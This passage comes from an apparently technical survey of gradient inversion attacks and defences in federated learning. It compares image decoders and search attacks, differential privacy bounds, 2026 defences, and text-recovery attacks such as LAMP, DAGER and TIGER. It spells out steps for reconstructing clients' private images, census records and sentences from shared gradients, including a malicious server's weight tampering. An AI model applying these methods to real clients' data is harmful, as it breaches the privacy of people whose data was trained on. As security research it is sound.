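Li and colleagues' attack GGL combines an adapted objective with an image generator. On faces with noise of standard deviation 0.1, it scored 11.1 decibels, compared with 3.1 for the best pixel search. On ImageNet photographs with the same noise, the scores were close (5.7 and 5.1 decibels), but GGL had a much better LPIPS (0.59 against 0.87). GGL failed on ImageNet by pixel error, but its pictures showed the composition of the originals. It also got around Soteria, the defence that alters a single layer's gradient, by using the zeros to identify which entries the client had removed.

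Yue, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Gives a False Sense of Security in Federated Learning*, describe a search that works with fewer unknowns. The attack, called ROG, takes three steps:

1. Represent each image of 128 by 128 pixels by a version a quarter as wide and high. This reduces the unknowns from 49,152 to 3,072 per image.
2. Enlarge the small image, compute its gradient and adjust the small image until the gradient fits.
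3. Sharpen the enlarged result with a neural network trained to restore degraded ImageNet photographs.

Yue and colleagues used ROG to attack batches of 16 photographs after five passes of local training. ROG needed about 100 iterations instead of 10,000 or more, and it improved LPIPS from about 0.7 to 0.2. Neither the smaller search space nor the sharpening network worked well without the other. The sharpening step makes ROG also depend on a trained network and outside images, although the network never takes a gradient as input.

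ROG recovered recognisable photographs when clients rounded each gradient entry to three bits or set 95 percent of the entries to zero. When clients sent only the sign of each entry, Yue and colleagues replaced the sign function with tanh in the trial gradients, as Wu and colleagues did for batches. The recovered pictures lost contrast, but the main objects remained visible. ROG also worked against Soteria and PRECODE, a defence that inserts a layer with random outputs into the network. These results weaken the argument that matching fails on compressed gradients. They do not show whether matching performs as well as a learned decoder, because Yue and colleagues did not compare ROG with one.

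### Starting the search from a decoder's output

Chen and Liu combined the two methods by starting IG from a decoder's picture. The table gives mean squared errors on exact gradients.

| Data and attacked network | IG alone | GIT alone | LTI, then IG | GIT, then IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, LeNet | 0.082 | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 0.080 | 0.032 | 0.009 | 0.002 |
| ImageNet, ResNet | 0.161 | 0.039 | 0.029 | 0.021 |
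| ImageNet, vision transformer | 0.175 | 0.034 | 0.029 | 0.019 |

On LeNet, GIT followed by IG reached 31.3 decibels, compared with 20.4 for GIT alone and 11.3 for IG alone. At 31.3 decibels, the typical error is about seven brightness steps out of 255. LPIPS fell to 0.0009, so the combination recovered the fine detail that GIT loses.

The combined attack used the same gradient as IG alone and differed only in where its search started, so IG's error of 0.082 was a failure of the search. The gradient also contained detail that GIT had not extracted. Comparing IG alone with GIT alone is therefore a poor way to judge how much the gradient reveals.

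The improvement was much smaller on ImageNet, where the best combination reached only 16.8 decibels on the ResNet and 17.2 on the vision transformer. The decoder's image may be too far from the original there for the search to reach it. Chen and Liu report the combination only for exact gradients. With noisy gradients, a search that keeps improving the fit may begin to reproduce the noise, as Meng and colleagues saw with their diffusion attack.

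### What differential privacy limits

Tests can show only how a defence performs against the attacks tried. Differential privacy limits every attack, including ones that do not exist yet. As Yue and colleagues write it, with M(d) for the message from a client that holds d, the guarantee for any two adjacent inputs d and d′ and any set S of messages is

P(M(d) is in S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(d′) is in S) + δ

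For protection against the server, any two images the client might hold must count as adjacent. A limit on reconstruction then follows in three steps:

1. Choose what counts as success, such as returning an image within a certain distance of the original. Let κ be the highest chance of success for an attacker who has not seen the message.
2. Suppose the client computed its message from a fixed stand-in image. The message would reveal nothing about the real image, so the attack would succeed with probability at most κ.
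3. Switching back to the real image can raise this probability by at most the factor e^ε, plus δ.

The result is

P(success) ≤ e^ε · κ + δ

The argument applies to any method of turning the message into an image, including a decoder, a search or a combination of the two. It also holds however much auxiliary data the attacker has, as long as κ accounts for that knowledge. The table leaves out δ, which is normally tiny.

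| ε | Limit if a blind guess succeeds one time in ten | Limit if it succeeds one time in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 0.0003% |
| 5 | none | 0.015% |
| 10 | none | 2.2% |
| 14 | none | none |

The same ε can therefore rule out an exact copy of a photograph but still let an attacker learn something easy to guess, such as a person's hair colour. This fits Yue and colleagues' warning that differential privacy may not protect individual attributes.

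The noise in the attack tests is far too weak for a useful privacy guarantee. Wu and colleagues write that ε is proportional to 1/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, but this requires a limit on the gradient's length. Suppose a client limits the length to 4 and adds noise with σ = 0.1. Over LeNet's 15,000 gradient entries, the noise has a total length of about 12, three times the limit. An attacker could still almost always distinguish two gradients of length 4 that point in opposite directions, because they are 8 apart, or 80 standard deviations. With δ = 0.00001, ε is about 3,500. LTI's success against noise of this strength is therefore consistent with the theory.

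Yue and colleagues also attacked FedCDP, a defence that limits each example's gradient and adds noise, at five settings with ε between 1.0 and 108. Their attack recovered most of an image's structure when the noise was as strong as the gradient. This was the weakest noise they tried, so it should correspond to ε = 108, which gives no protection. They also saw some structure at the strongest noise, where the model had lost much of its accuracy. If ε was 1 for the update the server received, the attack could have learned very little from it, so either that value does not describe that update or the sharpening network supplied some of the structure.

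Ren and Zhang (2026) prove in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* that noise keeps the reconstruction at least a certain distance from the true input, but only if the attacker returns an input whose gradient exactly equals the noisy one. Suppose a gradient has 100 entries that all equal the input x, and the client adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each. The formula gives a minimum distance of about 1, but an attacker can average the 100 entries and get a typical error of 0.1. A decoder trained on noisy gradients can learn to do this averaging, so the theorem's minimum does not apply to it.

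### Three defences published in 2026

Ren and Zhang's paper and two others from 2026 propose new defences, but none of them tested a learned decoder.

Ren and Zhang's defence, NODE, adds noise at right angles to the gradient, scaled to keep the cosine between the altered and original gradients at a fixed value, such as 0.2. At this setting, a CIFAR-10 classifier reached 90.3 percent accuracy, compared with 91.2 percent without a defence. Ren and Zhang tested five attacks, and their results show that testing a defence against only one is not enough. Pruning 90 percent of the gradient cut IG's SSIM from 0.47 to 0.04, but it cut the SSIM of CI-Net, which uses an untrained network as its prior, only from 0.99 to 0.85. NODE reduced CI-Net's SSIM to 0.24, or to 0.08 with a cosine of 0.1.

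Ren and Zhang also conclude that NODE has the same differential privacy guarantee as ordinary noise, under an assumption about gradient lengths. This cannot be true for a server that sees the individual update. Differential privacy requires that a message produced by one image be nearly as likely to come from another. If a client's gradient is (2, 0, 0), NODE changes only the last two entries, so the first is always 2. For an image with the gradient (0, 2, 0), the second entry is always 2. The server can therefore rule out almost any wrong image by computing its gradient and checking one number.

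Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Novel Federated Learning Framework for Defending Against Gradient Inversion Attacks*, propose HyperFL++. Each client shares only a hypernetwork, which generates the weights of the classifier's early layers, and keeps the last layer and the hypernetwork's input private. They argue that the server cannot invert the update because it cannot compute the necessary trial gradients. In a test on 50 CIFAR-10 images with one image per gradient, HyperFL++ reduced IG's score from 16.2 to 8.3 decibels.

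A decoder does not need to compute trial gradients for the client's particular model, so the server could train one on updates from many simulated clients with different private parts, much as TRACE trained on gradients computed with many different rewards. The update also remains closely related to the ordinary gradient because the hypernetwork's last layer is linear. Without compression, each row of that layer's gradient after a single training step is a multiple of the gradient for the weights the layer generates. HyperFL++ compresses this layer, so the server receives linear projections of that gradient instead. LTI's decoder for ResNet20 also works from a projected gradient, though HyperFL++'s projections have unknown scales.

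Wang and Su (2026), in *TIP*, add noise only to the 10 percent of convolutional channels that matter most for classification, and within those only to the finest patterns in the filters. On ten CIFAR-10 images, this lowered IG's score from 14.6 to 9.9 decibels and that of GIFD, which searches a generator's intermediate layers, from 20.4 to 11.2. Ordinary noise on all weights lowered the scores slightly further, to 9.2 and 10.3. The other 90 percent of channels reach the server unaltered, so an attacker could match only those, as Balunović and colleagues did with the unaltered layers under Soteria, or train a decoder on them.

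## Dependence on auxiliary data, and telling recovery from a plausible guess

The main objection to learned decoders is that attackers rarely have suitable data to train them on. Guo and colleagues argue that LTI needs images distributed much like the client's, and that a server may not know what those look like. They conclude that such attacks pose little threat. Chen and Liu, who build decoders themselves, concede that a large collection of similar data can be hard to obtain.

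### How many images a decoder needs

Wu and colleagues trained LTI on 500 to 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and used it to attack LeNet gradients computed from single images. The error fell as they added data, but 5,000 images worked nearly as well as 50,000. With only 500, LTI still had a lower error than IG and GIAS whenever the client applied a defence.

Chen and Liu found that the amount of data mattered more. They also used CIFAR-10, with a different version of LeNet and exact gradients. The table gives mean squared errors.

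| Auxiliary images | LTI | GIT | GIAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.039 | 0.027 | 0.049 |
| 2,000 | 0.033 | 0.021 | 0.045 |
| 5,000 | 0.027 | 0.015 | 0.036 |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 0.010 | 0.027 |

LTI's error fell by almost half between 5,000 and 10,000 images, so 5,000 were not enough here. But even with 1,000 images, both decoders did better than returning the average colour, which would give an error of about 0.06. GIAS also improved with more data because its image generator needs training, so the objection applies to some gradient-matching attacks as well as to decoders.

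SEER, which trains its decoder together with a tampered model, also works with little data. Garov and colleagues recovered an image from 81 percent of batches after training on 2,500 photographs, 92 percent with 5,000 and 94 percent with 50,000. Mean PSNR rose from 21.5 to 24.7 to 27.8 decibels. They augmented the data by randomly flipping, rotating and recolouring each photograph. This matters most for large batches, where the same few extreme images would otherwise repeatedly be the brightest or reddest.

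### Images of the wrong classes

Wu and colleagues also split CIFAR-10 into two groups of five classes. The client's images came from one group, and the attacker's came from both in varying proportions. When 1 percent of the attacker's images, or 250, showed the client's classes, LTI still had a lower error on defended gradients than either matching attack. On gradient signs, its error was at most 0.02, compared with 0.091 for GIAS. When the attacker had no images from the client's classes, LTI's error was very high.

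It is surprising that 250 images make so much difference, because the two groups have much in common. Both must have included animals, since CIFAR-10 has six animal classes and only four vehicle classes. The labels may matter more than the pictures. As in iDLG, only the correct class has a negative error signal in the last layer. A decoder trained on one group is never trained on a gradient with a negative signal for a class in the other group, so the client's gradients differ from its training gradients even if the pictures are similar. If this is the cause, an attacker can easily fix it by computing gradients for pictures with any label. Training on pictures of ships labelled as aeroplanes, for example, would test the explanation.

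Chen and Liu tested partial mismatches. In the CIFAR-10 test, the attacker and the client each had eight classes, six of which they shared. In the ImageNet test, only six of the client's 53 classes were also among the attacker's. They also trained on FER, a general dataset of facial expressions, and attacked images from Jaffe, a dataset of Japanese women. The table again gives mean squared errors.

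| Attacker's data | Client's data | GIAS | LTI | GIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, classes 1–8 | CIFAR-10, classes 3–10 | 0.065 | 0.029 | 0.020 |
| ImageNet, classes 1–53 | ImageNet, classes 48–100 | 0.061 | 0.049 | 0.043 |
| FER faces | FER faces | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.018 |
| FER faces | Jaffe faces | 0.042 | 0.033 | 0.030 |

With the mismatch, both decoders' error on CIFAR-10 was about twice as high. If all classes were equally common, a quarter of the client's images came from new classes. If LTI's error on the familiar classes stayed at 0.015, its error on the new ones must have been about 0.07, slightly worse than returning the average colour. That would agree with the failure Wu and colleagues saw when every class was new.

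The mismatch did less harm on ImageNet, probably because the decoders recovered little detail there even without it. LTI's error on ImageNet in the main test was 0.043. On faces, changing the collection raised both decoders' errors by about two thirds and more than doubled GIAS's error.

Chen and Liu attribute GIT's robustness to its structure, which leads it to learn the shared model's weights instead of the appearance of the training images. GIT had the lowest error in every row, but on CIFAR-10 and faces its error grew by about the same proportion as LTI's. Unfamiliar data degraded GIAS the most. Guo and colleagues found the same weakness in GGL, which searches the latent codes of a fixed generator. With a generator trained on ImageNet, its reconstructions of CIFAR-100 images did not show similar objects.

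### Filling the gap with synthetic images

An attacker with no images of the client's classes can make artificial ones. Wu and colleagues did this with the discrete cosine transform, which describes an image as a sum of wave patterns, from gradual changes across the whole picture to fine stripes. Each pattern has a coefficient that gives its strength. The method has four steps:

1. Convert the available images into coefficients.
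2. Compute the mean and variance of the coefficients over all these images.
3. Draw new coefficients at random from a Gaussian distribution with this mean and variance.
4. Convert the new coefficients back into pixels, and add the resulting images to the training data.

The synthetic images show no real objects, but their balance of coarse and fine patterns is similar to that of photographs. Two neighbouring pixels show why this helps. Neighbours in photographs are usually similar. Suppose the available pairs are (0.2, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.8). If the attacker draws each pixel separately, mismatched pairs such as (0.2, 0.8) are as common as matching ones. The cosine transform instead describes each pair by its average and its difference. The average varies between these pairs but the difference is always zero, so every new pair drawn this way also matches.

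The following errors are for single images and LeNet. "LTI, repaired" is the decoder trained on the wrong classes plus synthetic images.

| Attack | Attacker's data | Exact | Signs only | 99% pruned | Noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTI | Client's classes | 0.004 | 0.014 | 0.029 | 0.012 |
| LTI, repaired | Other classes | 0.015 | 0.036 | 0.045 | 0.029 |
| GIAS | Client's classes | 0.001 | 0.091 | 0.043 | 0.124 |
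| IG | None | 0.022 | 0.116 | 0.138 | 0.150 |

The repaired decoder's errors were 1.6 to 3.8 times those of LTI with suitable data, but lower than IG's in every column. GIAS did slightly better than the repaired decoder on pruned gradients, but it had images of the client's classes. The repaired decoder recovered little from pruned gradients, since its error of 0.045 was not far below that of the average colour.

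When Wu and colleagues fitted the Gaussian to pixel values instead of coefficients, the error on exact gradients tripled to 0.045. So realistic image statistics matter, even if unfamiliar labels explain part of the original failure. For text, an attacker can train a decoder on random words drawn according to their frequency.

### From everyday photographs to skin lesions

SEER worked despite a much larger change of subject. Garov and colleagues trained it on CIFAR-10 and then attacked batches of 128 images from other collections. On ISIC2019, a collection of skin-lesion photographs, it recovered an image from 98 percent of batches, compared with 94 percent on CIFAR-10 itself, though the mean PSNR was slightly lower (26.9 decibels against 27.8). On Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small everyday photographs, it recovered an image from 80 percent of batches, with a mean PSNR of 23.7 decibels.

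When the skin-lesion test was repeated at 224 by 224 pixels with batches of 64, a version trained on a subset of ImageNet succeeded in 76 percent of batches, almost the same rate as on the kind of photographs it was trained on (77 percent). The skin conditions were clearly identifiable.

This difference from LTI probably arises because the server also trains the shared model. It can make the gradient carry the chosen image's pixels in a form from which a linear decoder can recover them, whatever the image shows. LTI has to use the gradient of an ordinary model, and its decoder fills in details that the gradient doesn't determine with what was typical of its auxiliary data. The skin-lesion result is therefore poor evidence that an honest-but-curious server could train a decoder on everyday photographs and use it on medical images.

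The success measure, PSNR, may also have favoured skin images. Garov and colleagues suggest that a high PSNR is easier to reach when an image's pixel values cover a narrow range. A close-up of fairly even skin might pass their threshold of 19 decibels with little more than the right average colour. SEER's mean of 26.9 decibels corresponds to a typical error of about 4.5 percent, which suggests that it recovered more than the average colour. Scoring plain-coloured images the same way would show how much more it recovered.

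SEER's first reconstructions of skin images were too bright and too red, so Garov and colleagues multiplied them all by a single factor, chosen so that 90 percent of the recovered images fell within the valid pixel range. An attacker can do this without seeing the originals. On CIFAR-10 photographs with severely reduced contrast, the same correction raised the success rate from 0.6 to 98 percent, so SEER had recovered the content but at the wrong scale.

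### Replacing the gradient with noise

When auxiliary data closely resemble the client's, a reconstruction may look right because the attack has learned what such images usually look like, even if the gradient contributed very little. *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (2026) calls visible artefacts Type-I hallucinations and plausible detail that the measurement does not support Type-II hallucinations. In gradient inversion, the measurement is the gradient.

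Guo and colleagues tested this on GGL by replacing the client's gradient with random noise. They still gave the attack the correct label, and it produced convincing images of the right kind of object. BigGAN, the generator they used, takes the class as a separate input. If the class is goldfish, almost any latent code gives a picture of a goldfish, even if the search doesn't find the right code.

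The test also casts doubt on GGL's apparent robustness. GGL's images looked equally good with larger batches, trained models and several steps of local training, all of which made IG's reconstructions worse. If GGL's images hardly depend on the gradient beyond the label, these conditions would have little effect on them.

An attacker usually reads the label from the gradient, so GGL reveals something about the client's data. But a matching class is no evidence that the attack has recovered the pose, the background or a particular person. The noise test also doesn't prove that GGL never recovers such details. In earlier face experiments by Li and colleagues, GGL's reconstructions matched the person's hair and head position, which the class label alone wouldn't provide. Guo and colleagues judged the noise test by eye. Scoring the images produced from noise and from the real gradient against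 the same originals would measure how much the gradient added.

A decoder trained on squared error is less likely to mislead in this way, because if it had only the label, its best output would be a blurred average of that class. Sharpening the output with a generative model would remove this advantage, because the added detail could look convincing whether or not it was correct.

*Exploring User-level Gradient Inversion with a Diffusion Prior* (2024) describes a related trade-off in an attack that recovers a single image to represent a user's whole batch. The diffusion model was prone to hallucinate in the late denoising steps, which add fine detail. Skipping those steps might allow private attributes to be inferred more accurately from the image, but the image would look worse.

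### Checking a result without the original

Unlike a researcher, an attacker cannot check a reconstruction against the true image. Gradient matching at least lets the attacker measure how closely the reconstruction's gradient matches the shared one. But a wrong input can still match perfectly, because different inputs, known as twin data, can produce the same gradient.

In Zhu and Blaschko's example, the twin was a copy of the image with extremely small pixel values, so the noise left by the search stood out. They also found that DLG worked better when it started from another image of the correct class, which was usually closer to the true image than to the twin. A photograph is still recognizable when darkened, but a scaled copy of a patient's blood values could be seriously misleading.

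Matching more gradient entries does not necessarily remove twins. *APRIL* (2021) examined vision transformers with trainable position markers. Twins appeared when the attack matched about 7.1 million gradient entries but none from the markers, but not when it matched 6.5 million entries that included the markers.

A decoder outputs an image with no measure of how well it matches the client's gradient, but a server can compute the mismatch afterwards. It runs the shared model on the reconstruction, calculates the gradient, applies the client's defence and compares the result with what the client sent. The server doesn't need to differentiate the defence, because it is using the mismatch only to check the image, not to improve it. Chen and Liu assume that attackers lack the weights. Such attackers could submit the reconstruction to the compromised client and collect its gradient, provided the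 client still has the same weights.

An imperfect reconstruction always leaves some mismatch, so the attacker needs to know how much to expect. It can find out by decoding auxiliary images that it kept out of training and comparing the mismatch with the actual error, which it can measure because it has the originals. This works only as well as the auxiliary images represent the client's.

Noise limits the precision of the check. If a client adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each of LeNet's 15,000 gradient entries, even the true image has a squared mismatch of about 150 (15,000 × 0.1²), give or take 2. A mismatch of 200 would show that the reconstruction is wrong, but a mismatch of 151 could come from the true image or from one with a slightly different gradient. A mismatch far below 150 would suggest that a search had started to fit the noise.

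### Certifying a recovered record

Diana and colleagues set a stricter standard, in which the attack itself must prove which of its results are correct. Their attack, VGIA, targets tables of numbers such as census records. It assumes a malicious server and a client that computes each gradient on its whole dataset. The server needs no auxiliary data, only the range of possible values for each entry. The attack proceeds as follows:

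1. The server gives all neurons in the first layer the same weights but different biases. Each neuron then responds only to records whose weighted sum exceeds a certain threshold.
2. It takes two neurons with neighbouring thresholds, rescales their gradients and subtracts one from the other. Records that activate both neurons cancel, leaving only those between the two thresholds, in what Diana and colleagues call a slice.
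3. In the next round, it divides each non-empty slice into smaller ones and gives the last layer new random weights, which changes every record's error signal.
4. It checks whether the old slice's weight gradient is a combination of the new slices' weight gradients. If so, each non-empty new slice contains exactly one record.
5. It divides that slice's weight gradient by its bias gradient to obtain the record.

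Suppose the two inputs from the earlier batch example, (2, −1, 3) and (0, 4, 1), have error signals of 0.5 and −0.25 in one round and 0.25 and 0.5 in the next. Suppose also that everything in the old slice falls into the same new slice.

| Records in the slice | Weight gradient, first round | Weight gradient, next round | One a multiple of the other? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only (2, −1, 3) | (1, −0.5, 1.5) | (0.5, −0.25, 0.75) | Yes |
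| Both | (1, −1.5, 1.25) | (0.5, 1.75, 1.25) | No |

Changing the error signal changes only the length of the gradient when a slice holds one record, but with two records it also changes the proportions in which they mix, and so the gradient's direction. Two records could pass the test only if the random weights preserved their proportions exactly, which has probability zero. The proof assumes that the records in a slice are linearly independent. This cannot hold if a slice contains more records than each record has entries, so the server may have to divide such slices further before the guarantee applies.

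Diana and colleagues attacked a client with 2,048 records from ACS Income, a collection of US census data. VGIA recovered every record within 11 rounds and had certified them all by round 12, with no false reconstructions. Their earlier attack, CTP, keeps dividing slices until they are narrower than a width the attacker chooses. Even with the ideal width, which a real attacker would not know, it took 20 rounds. After four rounds, it had produced nearly 1,000 correct records and about 430 false ones. Counting only the correct records would overstate the breach, because the attacker could not tell them from the false ones and so could not rely on any particular row.

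*SPEAR* can also verify its results with high probability, and it needs only an honest-but-curious server. However, the batch must contain fewer inputs than each input has entries. This condition is easy to meet with photographs that have 3,072 entries each, but rarely possible to meet with tables.

VGIA's certificate depends on conditions that many deployments do not meet. The attacked network must begin with a fully connected ReLU layer, and the client must accept weights without checking them, although identical weights in every first-layer neuron would be easy to spot. Added noise would stop the gradients from lining up exactly, so the server could not apply the test as it stands. Diana and colleagues leave such defences to future work.

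## Recovering text

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of 30,000 or more. Tokens can't be adjusted gradually the way pixels can, because no token lies halfway between "nice" and "door". An attacker who matches gradients therefore searches over embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model, then replaces each result with the nearest token. A learned decoder can skip this replacement because it can output a probability for every token at every position.

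Rounding to the nearest token can correct an error or make it worse. Suppose "nice" has the embedding (1.0, 0.2) and "good" has (0.9, 0.3), and the client wrote "nice". If the search ends at (0.98, 0.22), rounding recovers the word. If it ends at (0.94, 0.26), the nearest token is "good". A pixel error of this size would be hard to see, but here it changes the word. In *TAG*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2021) add that the sensitive part of a text may be a single name or date, so an attack must get particular tokens exactly right.

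Token accuracy is the fraction of positions with the right token. ROUGE-1 measures how many single words the recovered and original texts share, in any order. ROUGE-2 does the same for pairs of neighbouring words, so it drops when the order is wrong.

### Matching embeddings and reordering them

TAG is DLG with a different distance between the gradients:

D = ‖g′ − g‖₂ + α · ‖g′ − g‖₁

The first term is the ordinary Euclidean distance, and the second adds up the absolute differences. Most entries of a language model's gradient are close to zero, and a few large ones dominate the Euclidean distance. A single difference of 1 counts as much as 10,000 differences of 0.01 when differences are squared, but only as much as 100 of them in the second term. The weight α is larger for layers near the input.

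On sentences from three collections, TAG recovered 41 percent of the tokens from BERT's gradients, but its ROUGE-2 was only 8 percent, so it found many words without their order. Longer sentences were harder to recover, and a larger vocabulary also seemed to make recovery harder. *Decepticons* (2022) attributes the effect of vocabulary to TAG's search over labels, which becomes more uncertain as the vocabulary grows. But the smaller vocabulary in Deng and colleagues' test came from a Chinese version of BERT, so the models differed in more than vocabulary size.

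Balunović, Dimitrov and colleagues (2022), in *LAMP*, deal with word order separately. "Weather is nice" and "nice weather is" can produce similar gradients, but only one of them is likely English. Their attack repeats two stages:

1. Adjust the embeddings for 75 steps to reduce the gradient mismatch. A penalty keeps their average length close to that of real embeddings.
2. Try 200 random rearrangements, such as swapping two tokens or moving a phrase. Keep a rearrangement if it lowers the sum of the gradient mismatch and a penalty for improbable text, which the language model GPT-2 computes.

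The attack was tested on BERT with CoLA, a collection of short sentences labelled as grammatical or not. LAMP scored 90 percent on ROUGE-1 and 52 percent on ROUGE-2, compared with 79 and 10 percent for TAG. Without GPT-2, rearranging the tokens gave a ROUGE-2 of 27 percent, slightly worse than not rearranging them (30 percent), so the gradient mismatch alone was a poor guide to word order. GPT-2 has the same role here as an image generator in attacks on photographs, but it is easier to obtain because one general model covers most English text.

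Deng and colleagues had found that small models leak less than large ones, but LAMP, a stronger attack, recovered more text from a six-layer version of BERT than from the standard twelve-layer model.

### A probability for every token

LTI's text decoder takes the hashed gradient as input and predicts a token for each of 16 positions. Wu and colleagues trained it to give the true tokens high probability, using 8,551 sentences from CoLA or about 180,000 passages from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They attacked one text at a time, both when BERT was learning to classify CoLA sentences and when a three-layer transformer was learning to predict the next token in WikiText. The clients froze the embedding layer, whose gradient would otherwise reveal which words they used.

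The table gives token accuracy in percent. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.001 for BERT and 0.01 for the small transformer.

| Attacked model and text | Attack | Exact | Signs only | 99% pruned | Noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, CoLA | TAG | 8 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| BERT, CoLA | LTI | 62 | 64 | 59 | 54 |
| BERT, CoLA | LTI, trained on random words | 52 | 51 | 39 | 38 |
| Small transformer, WikiText | TAG | 74 | 100 | 34 | 64 |
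| Small transformer, WikiText | LTI | 90 | 71 | 71 | 82 |
| Small transformer, WikiText | LTI, trained on random words | 91 | 88 | 86 | 90 |

TAG's 8 percent on BERT understates how much text it recovered. Its ROUGE-1 was 51 percent, so it found about half the words but put most of them in the wrong place. LTI avoids this problem because each of its outputs belongs to a fixed position. In sample outputs from Wu and colleagues, LTI's errors tended to be common words such as "the", as expected from a decoder that outputs the most probable token when the gradient is ambiguous. The samples also contain markers for the start, end and unused positions of a sentence, which fill 5 of the 16 positions in one case. These markers are easy to guess, so if the accuracy includes them, it overstates how many words LTI recovered.

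Both attacks did better on the small transformer than on BERT. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because labels are easy to recover from gradients, and in next-token prediction the labels are the text itself. In the BERT test, the label is only a yes or no.

Wu and colleagues checked TAG's perfect score on signs because it looked suspicious, and concluded that the objective they had written for signs happened to work better than TAG's usual one. The new objective did not help on BERT, so they take the result as evidence that gradient matching is very sensitive to its objective. An attacker can always reduce an exact gradient to its signs, so on WikiText gradient matching could recover everything from exact gradients too, and LTI's 90 percent was not the best available result.

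Wu and colleagues did not compare LTI with LAMP. On BERT and CoLA without a defence, LTI's ROUGE-2 was 44 percent, below the 52 percent Balunović and colleagues reported for LAMP. With noise of standard deviation 0.001, LTI scored 32 percent and LAMP 43 percent. This does not prove that LAMP is better, because the set-ups differed and TAG also scored much higher in Balunović and colleagues' tests. But LTI's large lead over TAG may not extend to other gradient matching methods.

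### Why random words can be better training data

For the rows marked "random words", Wu and colleagues drew each training token independently, according to how often it occurs. On WikiText, the decoder trained on these meaningless sequences still beat the one trained on real text in all four columns.

An ideal decoder trained on enough real text would use everything in the gradient as well as the patterns in which words tend to follow each other, so it would do at least as well on real text. The result must therefore come from limits in the training data or the network.

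One likely cause is that words in real text predict their neighbours. If "San" is nearly always followed by "Francisco" in the auxiliary data, the decoder can predict the second word from the first word's effect on the gradient, and will then return "San Francisco" for a client who wrote "San Diego". Neighbouring words in random sequences don't predict each other, so the decoder has to learn how each position affects the gradient. Another possible cause is that an attacker can generate unlimited random sequences, while real text is limited. Training on WikiText passages with words swapped at random, without adding more passages, would help separate the two explanations.

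On CoLA, training on real sentences worked better than training on random words. The gradient of a yes-or-no classifier probably leaves more tokens undetermined, and knowledge of English helps fill them in. But this can't be the whole explanation, because on WikiText the advantage of random words was largest for gradient signs and pruned gradients, which also contain less information.

Word frequencies may be enough for an attacker targeting a next-token model. This weakens the objection that decoders need data like the client's, although a hospital's word frequencies would differ from Wikipedia's.

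### Exact recovery from attention layers

*DAGER* (2024) exploits the fact that text is made of discrete tokens. A transformer compares tokens in its attention layers, which contain linear layers. Each column of a linear layer's weight gradient is a weighted sum of the layer's inputs, which in the first attention layer are token embeddings. If the batch has fewer tokens than an embedding has entries, these sums span only part of the embedding space. An attacker can then test every token in the vocabulary and keep those whose embeddings lie in that part.

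Suppose embeddings have three entries, with "cat" at (1, 0, 1), "sat" at (0, 1, 1) and "dog" at (1, 1, 0). If the client's text contains only "cat" and "sat", every gradient column is a combination of their embeddings, such as (2, 1, 3) or (1, −1, 0), so its third entry equals the sum of the first two. "Cat" and "sat" pass this test, but "dog" fails. If the client also used "dog", the columns could span all three dimensions, in which case every word would pass.

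DAGER finds the tokens this way, then builds sentences with the second attention layer. In models such as GPT-2, each position depends only on the tokens up to that point, so the attacker can extend a sentence one token at a time and keep only the extensions that pass the test. For a batch of 32 sentences with 391 tokens, the test at the first layer reduced about 50,000 possible opening tokens to fewer than 300, and the test at the second layer reduced those to exactly the 32 correct ones.

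DAGER needs no auxiliary data, training or language model. With GPT-2 and batches of eight CoLA sentences, it scored 100 percent on both ROUGE measures, while LAMP scored 9 percent on ROUGE-1. With the seven-billion-weight LLaMA-2, whose embeddings have 4,096 entries, DAGER recovered at least 98 percent of words from batches of 128. GPT-2's embeddings have only 768 entries, and DAGER failed on that model when a batch contained more than 768 tokens.

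Models such as BERT are harder to attack because every position depends on the whole sentence, so the attacker cannot check a sentence token by token. DAGER's ROUGE-1 on BERT was 37 percent when recovering eight film reviews at a time.

### Noise and gradients from many clients

DAGER's test is sensitive to small errors. In the three-word example, noise tilts the plane, so even "cat" no longer lies exactly on it. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) replaces the yes-or-no test with a search that moves trial embeddings closer to the subspaces given by the first 15 layers. Like gradient matching, the search adjusts a trial input in small steps and rounds at the end, but it does not compare whole gradients.

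They attacked Gemma 3, a four-billion-weight language model, with 16 tokens per text. The table gives ROUGE-1 in percent.

| Texts in the batch | Attack | No noise | σ = 0.00001 | σ = 0.0001 | σ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | DAGER | 94 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | TIGER | 99 | 97 | 94 | 71 |
| 8 | DAGER | 86 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | TIGER | 92 | 84 | 28 | 19 |

DAGER may have scored zero partly because Kalikman and colleagues kept the first layer's tolerance at 0.00001, so tight that a small disturbance would make it reject a true token. DAGER also scored zero when they stored gradients in a 16-bit format, although *DAGER* reports over 99 percent on models quantised to 16 bits. The noise was also mild. Gemma's accuracy hardly fell until σ exceeded 0.01, so a client could add ten times the strongest noise in the table with little loss of accuracy.

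On an encoder (a model that, like BERT, reads the whole text at once), TIGER reached a ROUGE-1 of 91 percent for single texts, while LAMP reached only 10 percent. Noise of 0.00001 reduced TIGER's score to 48 percent.

Two other attacks address gradients that combine many texts. *SOMP* (2026) looks for a small set of candidate sentences whose gradients together explain the aggregate. Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, assume that the attacker is a client. It derives the average gradient from two successive versions of the shared model, subtracts its own contribution, and repeats three steps:

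1. Generate candidate sentences with the help of the gradient and the language model.
2. Accept a candidate only if its own gradient appears in the aggregate at a consistent strength across several tokens.
3. Subtract the gradients of all accepted sentences, which makes the remaining ones easier to find.

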